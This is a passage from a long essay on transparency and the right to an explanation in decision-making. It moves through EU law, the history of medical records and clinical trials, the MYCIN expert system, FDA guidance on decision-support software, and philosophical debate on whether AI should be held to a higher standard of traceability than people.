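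Ramotti, writing about Italian public law in *A Transparent Decision-Making in the Digital Age*, reaches a similar view of formulas. She distinguishes "fishbowl" transparency, which lets people look inside an administration and read its documents, from "reasoned" transparency, which gives them the grounds for what it did. Access to a program's source code provides only the first. She adds that the two are connected, since officials can't explain a decision unless they can find out what lay behind it. A welfare office that buys a scoring system may have promised people reasons that only the system's supplier could give.

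### Article 86

The GDPR right applies only when a computer effectively makes the decision. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make with a computer's help. If an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision with legal or similarly serious effects, the person affected can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. She has this right only if she believes the decision harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights.

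The high-risk systems covered by Article 86 include those for hiring, marking exams, awarding benefits, assessing credit and judging asylum claims. The article excludes systems that run critical infrastructure, and it doesn't cover most medical software because the Act lists that software separately. The right to an explanation applies only if other EU law doesn't already provide it, and legislation can restrict it, for instance in policing. The organisation that uses the system, not its developer, must give the explanation, and the article doesn't require it to reveal the model's code or weights.

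It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. Amendments that came into force in July 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Those duties are in the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in the ninth, so it appears to have kept its original date of 2 August 2026. However, it applies only to high-risk systems, and the postponed chapter contains the rules that define them. A company that refuses to explain a decision before December 2027 could plausibly argue that its system is not yet legally high-risk.

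### Causes without justifications

None of these rules entitles the person affected to the full calculation. Agencies and ministers must give a legal justification, lenders must give the main factors, and the two European rights require an explanation of how the system or the decision worked.

Listing the factors behind a decision is different from justifying it, and the law can require either one without the other. According to the commentary on American credit law, a lender whose system marked an applicant down for the age of her car must tell her so, even if she can't see what her car has to do with repaying a loan. She learns part of what caused the refusal, but the lender need not defend it in the letter. In *Chenery*, the managers could demand that the Commission defend its order on grounds that would survive in court, but the judges did not ask whether the commissioners had really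 acted on those grounds or had simply disliked seeing managers make so much money.

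## How medicine came to record and test its reasoning

A patient can ask why her doctor chose a drug for her and whether it works. Medicine developed separate ways to answer these questions. Case notes and consent rules made a doctor's reasoning about one patient visible to colleagues and, later, to the patient. Clinical trials tested a treatment on many patients and could show that it worked even if nobody knew why.

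### One patient's problems, numbered

Doctors recorded cases long before they recorded their reasoning. The *Epidemics*, Greek texts from around 400 BC traditionally attributed to Hippocrates, describe the illnesses of named patients day by day. One of them, Philiscus, took to his bed with a fever, passed black urine and died on the sixth day. The texts rarely mention what treatment these patients received, let alone why.

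Many hospitals still kept poor records in the early twentieth century. When the American College of Surgeons inspected 692 large hospitals around 1918, partly to see whether they kept a complete record of each patient, only 89 met its standard. The College reportedly burned the list to keep it from the newspapers.

Lawrence Weed, an American doctor who had also worked in laboratory research, wanted doctors to reason on the ward as carefully as scientists were supposed to. Weed (1968), in *Medical Records that Guide and Teach (Part I)*, called for a better organised record, more use of support staff and a more positive attitude to computers. Hospitals usually filed a patient's papers by who had produced them, with nurses' notes in one place and laboratory results in another. A doctor's own note might have looked like this (the patient is imaginary):

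> Tired. Knees better. Haemoglobin 9.1. Stop ibuprofen. Start paracetamol and iron. Refer for endoscopy.

Weed's problem-oriented record starts with a numbered list of everything that is wrong with the patient. Each later finding and order goes under the problem it concerns, divided into what the patient reports (subjective), what the doctor observes or measures (objective), what he makes of it (assessment) and what he will do (plan):

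> Problem 1: osteoarthritis of both knees
>
> Subjective: Much less pain since she began taking ibuprofen daily.
>
> Objective: Both knees bend fully. No swelling.
>
> Assessment: Under control, but ibuprofen may be causing problem 2.
>
> Plan: Replace ibuprofen with paracetamol.
>
> Problem 2: iron-deficiency anaemia, cause unknown
>
> Subjective: Tired for two months. Has noticed no bleeding.
>
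> Objective: Haemoglobin 9.1 g/dL, down from 12.8 last year. Iron stores low.
>
> Assessment: Probably losing blood slowly. Ibuprofen can make the stomach bleed, but at 68 she could also have a bowel tumour.
>
> Plan: Iron tablets. Camera examination of the stomach and bowel.

A colleague can't tell from the first note why the doctor stopped a drug that was helping. If the knee pain returns, the colleague might well put the patient back on ibuprofen. The second note contains a warning against that. It also lets the colleague question the doctor's reasoning, because it shows that the doctor didn't ask what the patient eats.

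Weed wanted doctors to name a problem only as precisely as the evidence allowed. If this doctor had written "bleeding ulcer" as problem 2, he would have recorded a guess as a fact, and the next doctor might not have looked for a tumour.

The assessment gives only the doctor's stated reasons. If he really ordered the camera examination because a similar patient once sued him, the note would read the same.

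The new record spread quickly. By 1977 a majority of American medical schools taught it, according to Froom's *An Integrated Medical Record and Data System for Primary Care* (1977). Froom expected all records to convert to it eventually. But nobody had tested it much. In 1974 there was still no proof that it improved patients' care, and no estimate of how much of doctors' time it took.

Weed wanted each patient to have a single lifelong record that computers could also use for prevention and research, according to *What has Changed after Dr. Lawrence Weed's paper in 1968?*. In a 2009 interview he was disappointed with the progress. Dunea (2015) calls his system well intentioned but complex and impractical. Its four headings have lasted better than the rest, and medical students still learn them by their initials, SOAP.

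### What the patient has to hear

Weed's notes were for other doctors. Courts gave patients their own right to an explanation through informed consent, the rule that a patient must understand the important risks of a treatment before agreeing to it.

In 1959 Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old FBI clerk, had spinal surgery. His surgeon, William Spence, put the risk of paralysis at about 1% but didn't tell him. The day after the operation Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he was paralysed from the waist down. He never fully recovered.

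American courts had usually asked whether a doctor had told the patient as much as other doctors would. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., asked instead what a reasonable person in the patient's position would want to know. It made exceptions for emergencies and for cases in which the information would seriously harm the patient. Many states kept the older test.

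The UK Supreme Court came to a similar view in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, which gave her a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician didn't tell her, because the obstetrician thought that the risk of serious injury to the baby was very small and that women who heard about it would ask for a caesarean, which she believed was not in their interest. The shoulders did get stuck, and the boy was born with cerebral palsy. The court held that doctors must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would care about it, or if they should know that this patient would. They must also discuss reasonable alternatives.

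A patient gets reasons before the decision because it is hers to make, whereas a prisoner or a rejected borrower gets them after somebody else has decided. Consent law requires the doctor to explain the risks and the options, but not how he arrived at them. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court ruled in *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* that a doctor needn't mention a treatment he considers unreasonable if a responsible body of medical opinion supports him. He can therefore rule out options without the patient knowing. She might find out from her notes, which American patients have been able to read online, mostly free of charge, since 2021.

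### Notes for insurers and lawyers

Doctors often complain that they now write their notes mainly for people who will never treat the patient. Rules from the 1990s for Medicare, the US government's insurance for older people, linked a doctor's fee to how much the note contained. A complete review of symptoms had to cover at least ten systems of the body, so a doctor treating a sore knee might record that the patient had no trouble hearing. Since 2021, the fee for an office visit has depended on how difficult the decisions were or how long the doctor spent.

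Lawyers warn doctors that if they didn't write something down, a court may assume they didn't do it. Auditors work under much the same rule, but doctors can easily comply by copying yesterday's note. *Characterizing the Source of Text in Electronic Health Record Progress Notes* (Wang, Khanna and Najafi, 2017) examined 23,630 notes from a San Francisco hospital. Doctors and students had typed 18% of the text and copied 46%, and the software had imported the other 36%.

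Importing a laboratory result is safer than retyping it, so these figures don't show that most of the text was useless. But a reader may have to read pages of it to find the one sentence about ibuprofen, and she can't easily tell whether the doctor reconsidered a copied assessment today. Many clinics now use AI systems that draft the note from a recording of the appointment. This saves typing, but the system can only guess at any reasoning the doctor didn't say aloud.

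### Counting who lived

Even a perfect clinical note can't show that a treatment works. Around 1830, a Paris doctor could have given excellent reasons for bleeding a patient with pneumonia. Leading physicians thought that inflammation caused most disease and that removing blood relieved it. France imported more than 40 million leeches for bloodletting in 1833.

Pierre Louis, a physician in Paris, tallied outcomes for 77 pneumonia patients who were bled. Of the 41 first bled in the first four days, 18 died (44%). Of the 36 first bled later, 9 died (25%). If bleeding cured pneumonia, starting early should have saved more patients. The survivors in the early group did recover about three days sooner, and Louis concluded only that bleeding did much less than doctors believed. His comparison was weak by later standards. He hadn't chosen who was bled early, so those patients may have been worse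 off to begin with, and he had no group that went without bleeding.

The British Medical Research Council avoided both problems in its trial of streptomycin, a new and scarce drug, published in 1948. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill used random numbers to divide 107 patients with severe tuberculosis of the lungs into two groups. Doctors gave 55 patients streptomycin and bed rest, and the other 52 bed rest alone. Because chance decided who got the drug, the groups were likely to be similar in other ways, including ones nobody had thought to measure. The specialists who judged the X-rays didn't know which patients had received the drug, so they couldn't favour it. After six months, 4 of the 55 patients given streptomycin had died, compared with 14 of the 52 given bed rest alone.

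The trial was not very open with its patients, and those in the second group never learned during their stay that they were in a study. The drug's benefit faded as the bacteria often became resistant to it, and within five years more than half of each group had died.

In 1992 a group led by Gordon Guyatt of McMaster University in Canada published a manifesto for "evidence-based medicine". They argued that intuition, unsystematic experience and an understanding of how a disease works were not sufficient grounds for a clinical decision, and that doctors should examine the results of clinical research. One of their examples was a 43-year-old man who had just had his first seizure. In the old way, a junior doctor asks her seniors, who tell her that the risk of another seizure is high, and she passes this on to him. In the new way, she searches the published studies and tells him that his risk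 is between 43% and 51% in the first year, but below 20% once he has gone 18 months without another seizure. Later rankings of evidence put randomised trials and summaries of several trials near the top, and usually put expert opinion and reasoning from how a disease works at the bottom.

A recent trial had shown why reasoning from mechanism ranked so low. People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors gave them drugs that suppress the extra beats. The trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo in patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed, and found that the drugs increased deaths. When the results appeared in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

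### The average and the next patient

Many clinicians replied that a trial gives the average result for a group, while a doctor has to treat one person. The objection is older than evidence-based medicine. In *An Introduction to the Study of Experimental Medicine* (1865), the French physiologist Claude Bernard imagined a surgeon who loses two in five of his patients when he removes bladder stones. The surgeon can't tell from that figure whether the next patient will die. Bernard also mocked a colleague who collected urine from a railway station used by people of many nations, believing he could analyse the average European urine.

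The reply has some merit. Most of the untreated patients in the streptomycin trial were still alive after six months, and some of the treated ones had died. Trials also tend to leave out very old people and people with several diseases. Aspirin prevents deaths after a heart attack, but it can make the stomach bleed, and a doctor would be careless to prescribe it to the woman with unexplained anaemia just because it helps patients on average. David Sackett, another founder of evidence-based medicine, wrote with colleagues in 1996 that research evidence can't replace clinical expertise, because somebody must still judge whether the evidence applies to the patient.

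But a doctor who departs from the average trial result for a particular patient can easily be misled. In 1988 a trial called ISIS-2, of about 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks, found that a month of daily aspirin reduced the share of patients who died of heart and circulatory disease within five weeks from 11.8% to 9.4%. To show how looking for exceptions can mislead, the researchers divided the patients by star sign. Aspirin seemed to do slight harm to those born under Gemini or Libra. Nobody took this as a reason to withhold aspirin from them, but if the same pattern had appeared in left-handed patients, or in those with a particular blood type, someone would probably have thought of an explanation.

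### Seventy-two years of unexplained aspirin

The German company Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899. In 1971 the British pharmacologist John Vane showed that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances involved in pain, fever and inflammation. For those 72 years, doctors prescribed it without knowing how it worked. At first they relied on what they saw in their patients, which is better evidence for a headache pill than for a cancer drug because a headache pill takes effect within about an hour. By the middle of the twentieth century, researchers had also compared aspirin with dummy pills and confirmed that it relieved pain.

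Since 1962 American law has required manufacturers to show through well-controlled studies that a new drug works. They don't have to explain how it works, but if nobody knows, they must state that on the label. Some philosophers now cite drugs whose workings are unknown to argue that tested accuracy should be enough for AI as well.

Knowing the mechanism is still useful, but it does not replace trials. Prostaglandins also protect the lining of the stomach, so Vane's discovery helped to explain why aspirin and ibuprofen can make it bleed. Companies used this knowledge to design painkillers that would spare the stomach. One of these, Vioxx, did cause fewer ulcers, but its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed that it increased heart attacks and strokes.

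### MYCIN, which could display its rules

In the 1970s researchers at Stanford University, led at first by Edward Shortliffe, wrote a program that tried to satisfy both demands. MYCIN advised doctors on which antibiotics to give for serious infections. It contained several hundred rules that the researchers had worked out with specialists. In plain English, one of them reads:

> If the bacteria are in the blood, the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, and they probably entered through the gut, then there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that they are Bacteroides.

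The 0.7 was a "certainty factor", an expert's estimate of how strongly the facts supported the conclusion. If a second rule supported the same conclusion with 0.4, MYCIN raised the total by 0.4 of the gap between 0.7 and 1, giving 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.82.

MYCIN worked backwards from possible conclusions. To find out whether the bacteria were Bacteroides, it looked for rules that ended in that conclusion and asked the doctor for any facts those rules needed. If she typed WHY when it asked a question, it displayed the rule it was trying to apply. If she later typed HOW, it listed the rules that had led to a conclusion. A doctor could read these rules and disagree with one of them, whereas a neural network's log contains only arithmetic.

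The researchers also tested MYCIN's advice in a 1979 study. Eight infectious-disease specialists rated treatments for ten patients with meningitis without knowing which came from the computer. They judged 65% of MYCIN's treatments acceptable, compared with 62.5% for the best of five Stanford specialists and 42.5% for the worst. The study was small, and it measured agreement among experts rather than how many patients recovered. Hospitals never used MYCIN in routine care, partly because a consultation could take half an hour of typing.

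William Clancey, who tried to use MYCIN for teaching, pointed out in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983) that its rules often left out their own justification. One rule excluded the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight. MYCIN could display that rule but not the reason for it, which is that the drug permanently stains growing teeth. A doctor who knew only the rule couldn't judge when to break it, for instance if a child might otherwise die. MYCIN's explanations were faithful, because they showed the rules that had produced its advice, but a student couldn't learn from them why the rules were good.

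### The software a doctor can check for herself

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that helps to diagnose or treat patients, and may demand evidence that they are safe and effective. In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act exempted some of this software. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists four conditions for the exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work from medical information, such as a laboratory result or a radiologist's report. It must make recommendations to a health professional rather than a patient. It must also enable the professional to "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

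This guidance replaced a 2022 version that had drawn criticism, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The new guidance isn't binding, but it sets out how the agency interprets the law. Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026) still treated it as current in November.

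One of the FDA's examples is a program that suggests what to do after a woman's annual mammogram. It uses her medical record, including the radiologist's report, and its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics. It fails the last condition because it doesn't show the doctor which information it takes from the record or which variables most influenced its suggestions. It also doesn't give enough detail about the patients in its data, such as their breast density and ethnicity, for doctors to judge whether the results apply to their own patients. By contrast, a program that lists treatments for kidney failure can pass if it identifies the guidelines it follows, shows how the patient meets their criteria and flags any missing data.

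A program that reads mammograms counts as a medical device, however well it explains its results. But if a radiologist has written "spiculated" in a report, software exempt from device regulation may use the word as ordinary medical information. A doctor who reviews the software's advice can then check every step except the radiologist's reading of the image.

Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021), in *Machine learning in medicine*, thought it unclear whether a doctor must fully understand a model to review it independently, or whether partial understanding might be enough. The 2026 guidance suggests that partial understanding is enough. It recommends a plain-language summary of the method, which may be machine learning, along with a description of the data and the results of validation studies. For each patient, the software should also supply the relevant facts and flag what is missing.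 The "basis" that the doctor reviews therefore consists partly of reasons and partly of evidence of past performance, and she does not have to be able to follow the calculation.

She also needs time to review it. The FDA worries about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestions, especially when they are in a hurry. It therefore treats a program that raises an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as a device. The National Law Review notes that the new guidance drops most of the language under which urgent uses automatically failed the third condition, but now discusses urgency under the fourth. MYCIN could display all its rules, but its advice on bacterial meningitis would probably fail too, because the disease can kill within a day.

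For exempt software, a doctor's review largely takes the place of the government's. Researchers have since tested how well clinicians catch a computer's mistakes when they see its reasons. A doctor who misses a mistake may also take more of the blame. Yoon and colleagues point out that a developer faces less scrutiny if doctors can interpret its model, which suggests that responsibility shifts to the doctors. They describe a lawsuit over a young woman who died after her doctor prescribed two weight-loss drugs that a program had recommended but that were unsafe for her. A medical expert said the doctor should have used his own judgement instead of following the program. The trial court ruled for the doctor and the software company because it thought the expert didn't know enough about programming, but an appeals court overturned the ruling.

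Language models make the last condition harder to apply, because they can produce a plausible basis for almost any recommendation. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering tests modelled on the way doctors train and qualify. A device would first undergo a broad test of its medical knowledge, safety and communication, and then have to perform well under real or realistic clinical conditions. The FDA's paper is preliminary and does not commit the agency to any policy.

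Groups representing hospitals and doctors have urged the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that these groups consider developers best equipped to evaluate the devices. The exemption for decision software rests on the opposite assumption, that a doctor can evaluate the software's advice herself.

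## The view that AI should be more traceable than people

A doctor can take a colleague's advice without knowing what went on in the colleague's head. Some philosophers and computer scientists think she should ask for more explanation when the advice comes from a machine. Most of their arguments concern how software differs from a person doing the same job, so they needn't believe that people are especially open about their reasoning.

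### One mistake in every branch

Suppose a bank has 500 loan officers, and one of them wrongly believes that people who rent their homes don't repay. She turns away some good customers, but a renter who tries another branch will probably be treated more fairly. If the bank replaces all 500 with one model that makes the same mistake, renters get the same answer at every branch, and at any other bank that bought the model. Second opinions also lose much of their value, because a second copy of a network won't catch the tumours the first one missed, as a second radiologist often would.

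Scale also makes repairs easier, since an engineer can correct every copy at once, but the damage grows until someone finds the mistake.

A loan officer is also easier to hold to account than a language model. A lawyer can question her under oath, and she may lose her job, so she has a reason to be careful. A language model will answer questions about a decision, but it has no job to lose. The company behind the model does have something to lose, but Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that the company isn't necessarily responsible for individual predictions. Her main example is COMPAS, the secret risk score from Eric Loomis's sentencing. It needs more than 130 pieces of information, and if people enter 1% of them incorrectly, about 73% of reports will contain at least one mistake. A prisoner could spend extra years in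 jail because of a typing error, without the company being penalised.

### Mistakes that nobody thinks to look for

Software can also go wrong in ways that people don't. Grote (2023) writes in *The Allure of Simplicity* that image-recognition networks have tended to rely on texture where people rely on shape. He cites a 2021 study in which many networks that detected Covid-19 from chest X-rays were using the image's edges, text printed on it, or the position of the patient's shoulders. Rudin mentions an earlier network that picked up on the word "portable", which appeared on images from portable X-ray machines. Newer networks may not make these mistakes, but hospitals designed their checks for human readers, who get tired and overlook things, and those checks don't test whether a diagnosis was based on text printed on the image.

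Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, uses this difference to answer people who defend opaque AI by pointing to opaque humans. John Zerilli and colleagues had argued in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics overestimate how transparent people are. Hill accepts that AI may be just as transparent as people, but he thinks the important question is what happens in the part nobody can see. The hidden processes behind human decisions evolved slowly and are much the same in everyone, while developers build AI systems quickly, from different data and for different goals.

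Hill's most dramatic example comes from philosophers such as Nick Bostrom, who fear that an AI system might carry out its instructions by turning the universe into paper clips. No human official would do that, however inscrutable she was. His everyday example is racism, which is fairly predictable in humans, whereas a model could discriminate in new ways that nobody has learned to look for. The problem would be harder to notice if the model also gave plausible reasons afterwards.

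Hill's complaint that AI systems are too varied can be true even if, as in the argument from scale, they are also too alike. Copies of one model behave identically, but they may behave quite differently from a rival model or from next year's version. An inspector who has learned one model's weaknesses may have to start again after an update.

Hill is perhaps too generous to people, as the French deputy Goupil's fear of murder by verdict suggests. And if the concern is that AI's hidden processes are unstable or unsafe, long observation might show whether they are without anyone looking inside. Hill more or less concedes this when he writes that there might be no relevant difference between AI and people if there were one kind of AI, which changed as slowly as people do and had proved as predictable over a long time. His argument therefore supports holding present systems to a higher standard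 than people, but not permanently.

### When beliefs and aims explain too little

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, give two other arguments for a higher standard. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining what a thing does by its physics, by its design, and by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and aims. People normally justify themselves in the last way ("I braked because I thought the child would run out"), and Zerilli and colleagues think the same kind of explanation should be enough for AI.

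The argument from determination concerns systems that malfunction. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 Max flown by Lion Air crashed, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had indicated that the plane's nose was too high, and the flight-control software pushed it down. The useful explanation for anyone trying to prevent another crash is that the designers had let the software depend on a single sensor. An explanation in terms of beliefs and aims, such as that the software "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it, does not help them.

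Günther and Kasirzadeh admit that people sometimes need this kind of explanation too. If a neurological disorder makes a patient swear at strangers, a doctor explains the swearing by citing the disorder rather than the patient's opinion of the strangers. But scientists can seldom trace a human decision to the brain's wiring, while engineers can often trace a program's output to its design. Engineers also chose that design and can change it, which makes them more responsible for what the program does than anyone is for another adult's decisions.

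The argument from proper black boxes concerns systems that work. A network might detect dogs in pictures from 1,200 numbers, each giving the colour of one pixel. Along the way it might calculate x₁⁷ × x₄ × ∛x₅ ÷ x₂³. This quantity may help it detect dogs, but it doesn't correspond to "has four legs" or any other belief that people could name. Nobody can state the network's reasons, so Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that people must rely on an explanation of its design.

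The argument from determination is the stronger of the two. Boeing's software was conventional, and its engineers could say what each part was for, but someone who knew the dog network's whole design, including its layers, training data and weights, still couldn't say why it mistook a particular cat for a dog. The argument from black boxes also fits chatbots less well than image classifiers, because users can often predict what a chatbot will do by supposing that it wants to help and believes that Paris is in France. Günther and Kasirzadeh treat the higher standard only as a default, which people might set aside if it kept a powerful but opaque system from achieving a breakthrough.

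### Three rules instead of 130 factors

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, people should build interpretable models instead of trying to explain black boxes. If post hoc explanations agree with the model 90% of the time, they are wrong 10% of the time, and a person who receives one can't tell whether it is wrong.

An explanation can predict a model's outputs well and still name the wrong factors. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race. A second model could imitate it fairly well by using race, and a defendant who relied on the second model as an explanation would wrongly conclude that the first predicted his arrest because he is Black. Black defendants might still fare worse under the first model, but their lawyers would have to challenge its use of criminal records. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made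 this mistake about COMPAS in 2016.

She also denies that accuracy usually requires complexity, at least for tabular data, which come in rows and columns with meaningful headings such as age or income. On data from Broward County, Florida, a computer-generated set of three rules predicted arrests about as accurately as COMPAS:

> If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
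>
> Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
>
> Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
>
> Otherwise, predict no arrest.

These rules predict an arrest for a 23-year-old with two earlier offences, but not once he turns 24. Anyone who reads the rules can see that this is odd, and his lawyer could use it to challenge the prediction.

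Rudin's other evidence includes a 2018 credit-scoring competition whose organisers asked for a black box with an explanation attached. An interpretable entry did just as well as the black boxes and won a prize. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%, and the team gained more by reading the results and correcting the data. Her theory is that a limited set of data usually allows many different models to perform almost equally well, and that at least one of them is likely to be simple. Much of her evidence comes from her own projects, and finding a simple model can take a lot of computing and expert time.

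Images are harder because a single pixel means nothing. Rudin's solution was a network that compares parts of a picture with parts of its training pictures. To identify a clay-coloured sparrow, it matches the head, throat and feathers with stored examples and adds up the weighted scores. She reported that such networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on. Grote discusses a 2021 network that examines mammograms by a similar method. He doubts that fully simple models are feasible in medicine and thinks these mixed models are more promising. But a doctor can follow only the last part of the calculation. A neural network still determines how closely one mass resembles another, just as a radiologist uses trained judgement to decide whether a mass is "spiculated".

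Rudin's claim is weakest for language. Leading language models have many billions of weights, and nobody has built one of similar ability whose calculations a person could follow. In late 2025 OpenAI researchers trained language models in which nearly all the weights were zero, and traced how one chose the right closing quotation mark. These models were much smaller than commercial ones, and much of what they did remained unexplained. A lender can probably do without a neural network if it only needs to weigh income and past payments, but it needs one if it wants software to read applicants' letters.

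### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s an American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project and what went wrong with it. The most accurate model was a neural network. Given one patient who had died and one who had survived, it rated the one who died as the higher risk 86% of the time on one set of data. Logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each factor, did so 77% of the time.

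The researchers were also testing a program that produced readable rules. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that, according to one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, so the researchers asked them about the rule. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals often sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If a hospital had used the rule to send asthmatics home, it would have taken away the care that had kept them alive.

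A test on past patients would have made this mistake look correct. Suppose, using imaginary numbers, that 1,000 patients with asthma all went to intensive care and 50 died, but 200 would have died at home. One model puts their risk of death at 5% and another at 20%. On the records, the first model looks perfect and the second looks badly wrong. A hospital that relied on the test would choose the first model and might send the next 1,000 home, where 200 would die instead of 50. Keeping some patients out of the training data for a final test, as researchers normally do, wouldn't have revealed the mistake, because those asthmatics had received intensive care too.

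Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, points out that the records correctly showed who died under the care they actually received. But doctors deciding whom to admit needed to know who would die if everyone received the same care, which the records didn't show. Caruana notes that an insurer could sensibly use the uncorrected model, because it wants to know how many patients will actually die.

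Nobody had seen the asthma pattern in the neural network, but the researchers were confident it was there. They knew ways to correct it, such as retraining the network without asthmatics, but they rejected the network because they didn't know what else it had learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received extra care and so looked safe to send home. They chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

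Caruana and colleagues later applied a newer interpretable method to 14,199 patients from the project. The model has a graph showing how each factor affects the risk, plus a few graphs for pairs of factors, and it adds up the scores a patient gets from them. A total of −2.2 means an estimated risk of about 10%, and adding a hypothetical score of −0.3 for asthma would lower it to 7.6%. A doctor who noticed this could change the asthma score to +0.3, which would raise the estimate to 13%. The model ranked pairs of patients correctly 86% of the time, compared with 84% for logistic regression and 85% for two more complicated methods.

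### What a readable model can miss

The newer model also rated patients with heart disease or a history of chest pain as lower risk, probably because they too had received faster and more aggressive care. The readable rules from the 1990s hadn't included these patterns. Someone who used the rules to guess what the neural network had learned would have corrected it for asthma and missed the other two.

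Readers also tend to catch only mistakes that contradict something they already know. The doctors questioned the asthma rule because they knew asthma was dangerous. They might have accepted an equally misleading rule about an obscure blood test, or thought of a reason for it. In the newer model, risk jumps at about age 67. Caruana and colleagues suggest this might be because retirement changes people's activity or health insurance, but they warn that people who can read the graphs are tempted to treat correlations as causes.

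Researchers can also check an opaque model without reading it. They could have entered the same patient into the neural network twice, once with asthma and once without, and compared the results. The records of the 14,199 patients covered 46 factors, so testing each factor this way would take 46 comparisons per patient, and testing every pair would involve 1,035 combinations. Nobody could test every combination of pixels in an X-ray. Opaque models are easiest to probe on the same data for which readable models are easiest to build, which counts against Rudin's view.

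Choosing a more traceable model can also make predictions less accurate. Logistic regression put 77% of pairs of patients in the right order, compared with 86% for the more accurate model, so a hospital that relied on it might have sent some of the wrong people home. The philosopher Alex John London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply that an accurate prediction helps a patient only if the doctor responds to it well. She may ignore a system she doesn't understand, so a less accurate one that she does understand could save more lives. That is possible, but hospitals would have to measure it for each system.

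### What the view would forbid

Under Günther and Kasirzadeh's arguments, a manufacturer could not refuse to explain its design on the grounds that surgeons aren't asked to explain how their neurons work, but no type of model would be banned outright. Hill would want more than plausible reasons from a developer whose system hadn't yet been shown to be stable and safe.

Rudin considers banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Courts would have to give up COMPAS, and lenders might have to give up some credit scores they can now use if they explain the results. Hospitals could keep a network that reads mammograms until someone built an equally good interpretable model. Rudin admits that if governments applied the ban too broadly, companies might abandon useful work.

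Her weaker proposal would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are at the same task. Companies would then have to try them, and buyers could see how much accuracy the black box added.

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) is stricter. It rejects black boxes for high-stakes decisions "unless absolutely necessary" and doubts that they are ever necessary. Under that rule, a welfare office couldn't let a language model reject claims if a checklist of income and savings would do, however sensible the model's written reasons looked. The office could still use the model for low-stakes work such as sorting the post.

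## The view that AI and people should meet the same standard

When a welfare officer rejects a claim, she has to tell the claimant which condition he failed to meet and what evidence shows it. She does not have to explain how her brain reached the decision. Supporters of the same standard think that an office using a computer to reject the claim owes him the same kind of reason, without an account of the computer's internal workings.

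The best-known argument for holding AI and people to the same standard comes from John Zerilli, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and Colin Gavaghan, who worked in philosophy, computer science and law at the University of Otago. Their *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2018) was partly a response to draft guidelines from the IEEE, an association of engineers. The IEEE recommended that a system's "logic and rules" be available to its overseers where possible, and raised the idea of AI that could give reasons "illuminating the cognitive processes" behind its conclusions.

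Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation of decisions made by AI, because nobody can appeal against a decision without knowing its grounds. They disagree with the guidelines about how deep the explanation should go.

They then argue that people don't explain their own decisions that deeply. An official can give reasons, but much of her thinking may consist of hunches and first impressions that those reasons leave out. A credit checker would be unlikely to mention an applicant's appearance in a decision letter, but the paper quotes a researcher who thinks a well-groomed young person has a better chance of getting a loan from a human checker than someone unshaven and dishevelled.

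Reasons like his are still good enough for most purposes, because people usually want them to judge whether an action was justified. Someone who spent months choosing a house will explain the choice in a few sentences, naming the factor that mattered most. Official decisions have stricter rules about which reasons count. A man can refuse to move to Auckland because he doesn't like Auckland, but a public body couldn't give that reason. A council deciding whether to put fluoride in the water still combines factual beliefs with aims, much as the house buyer does. Extra technical detail would probably make either decision harder to understand.

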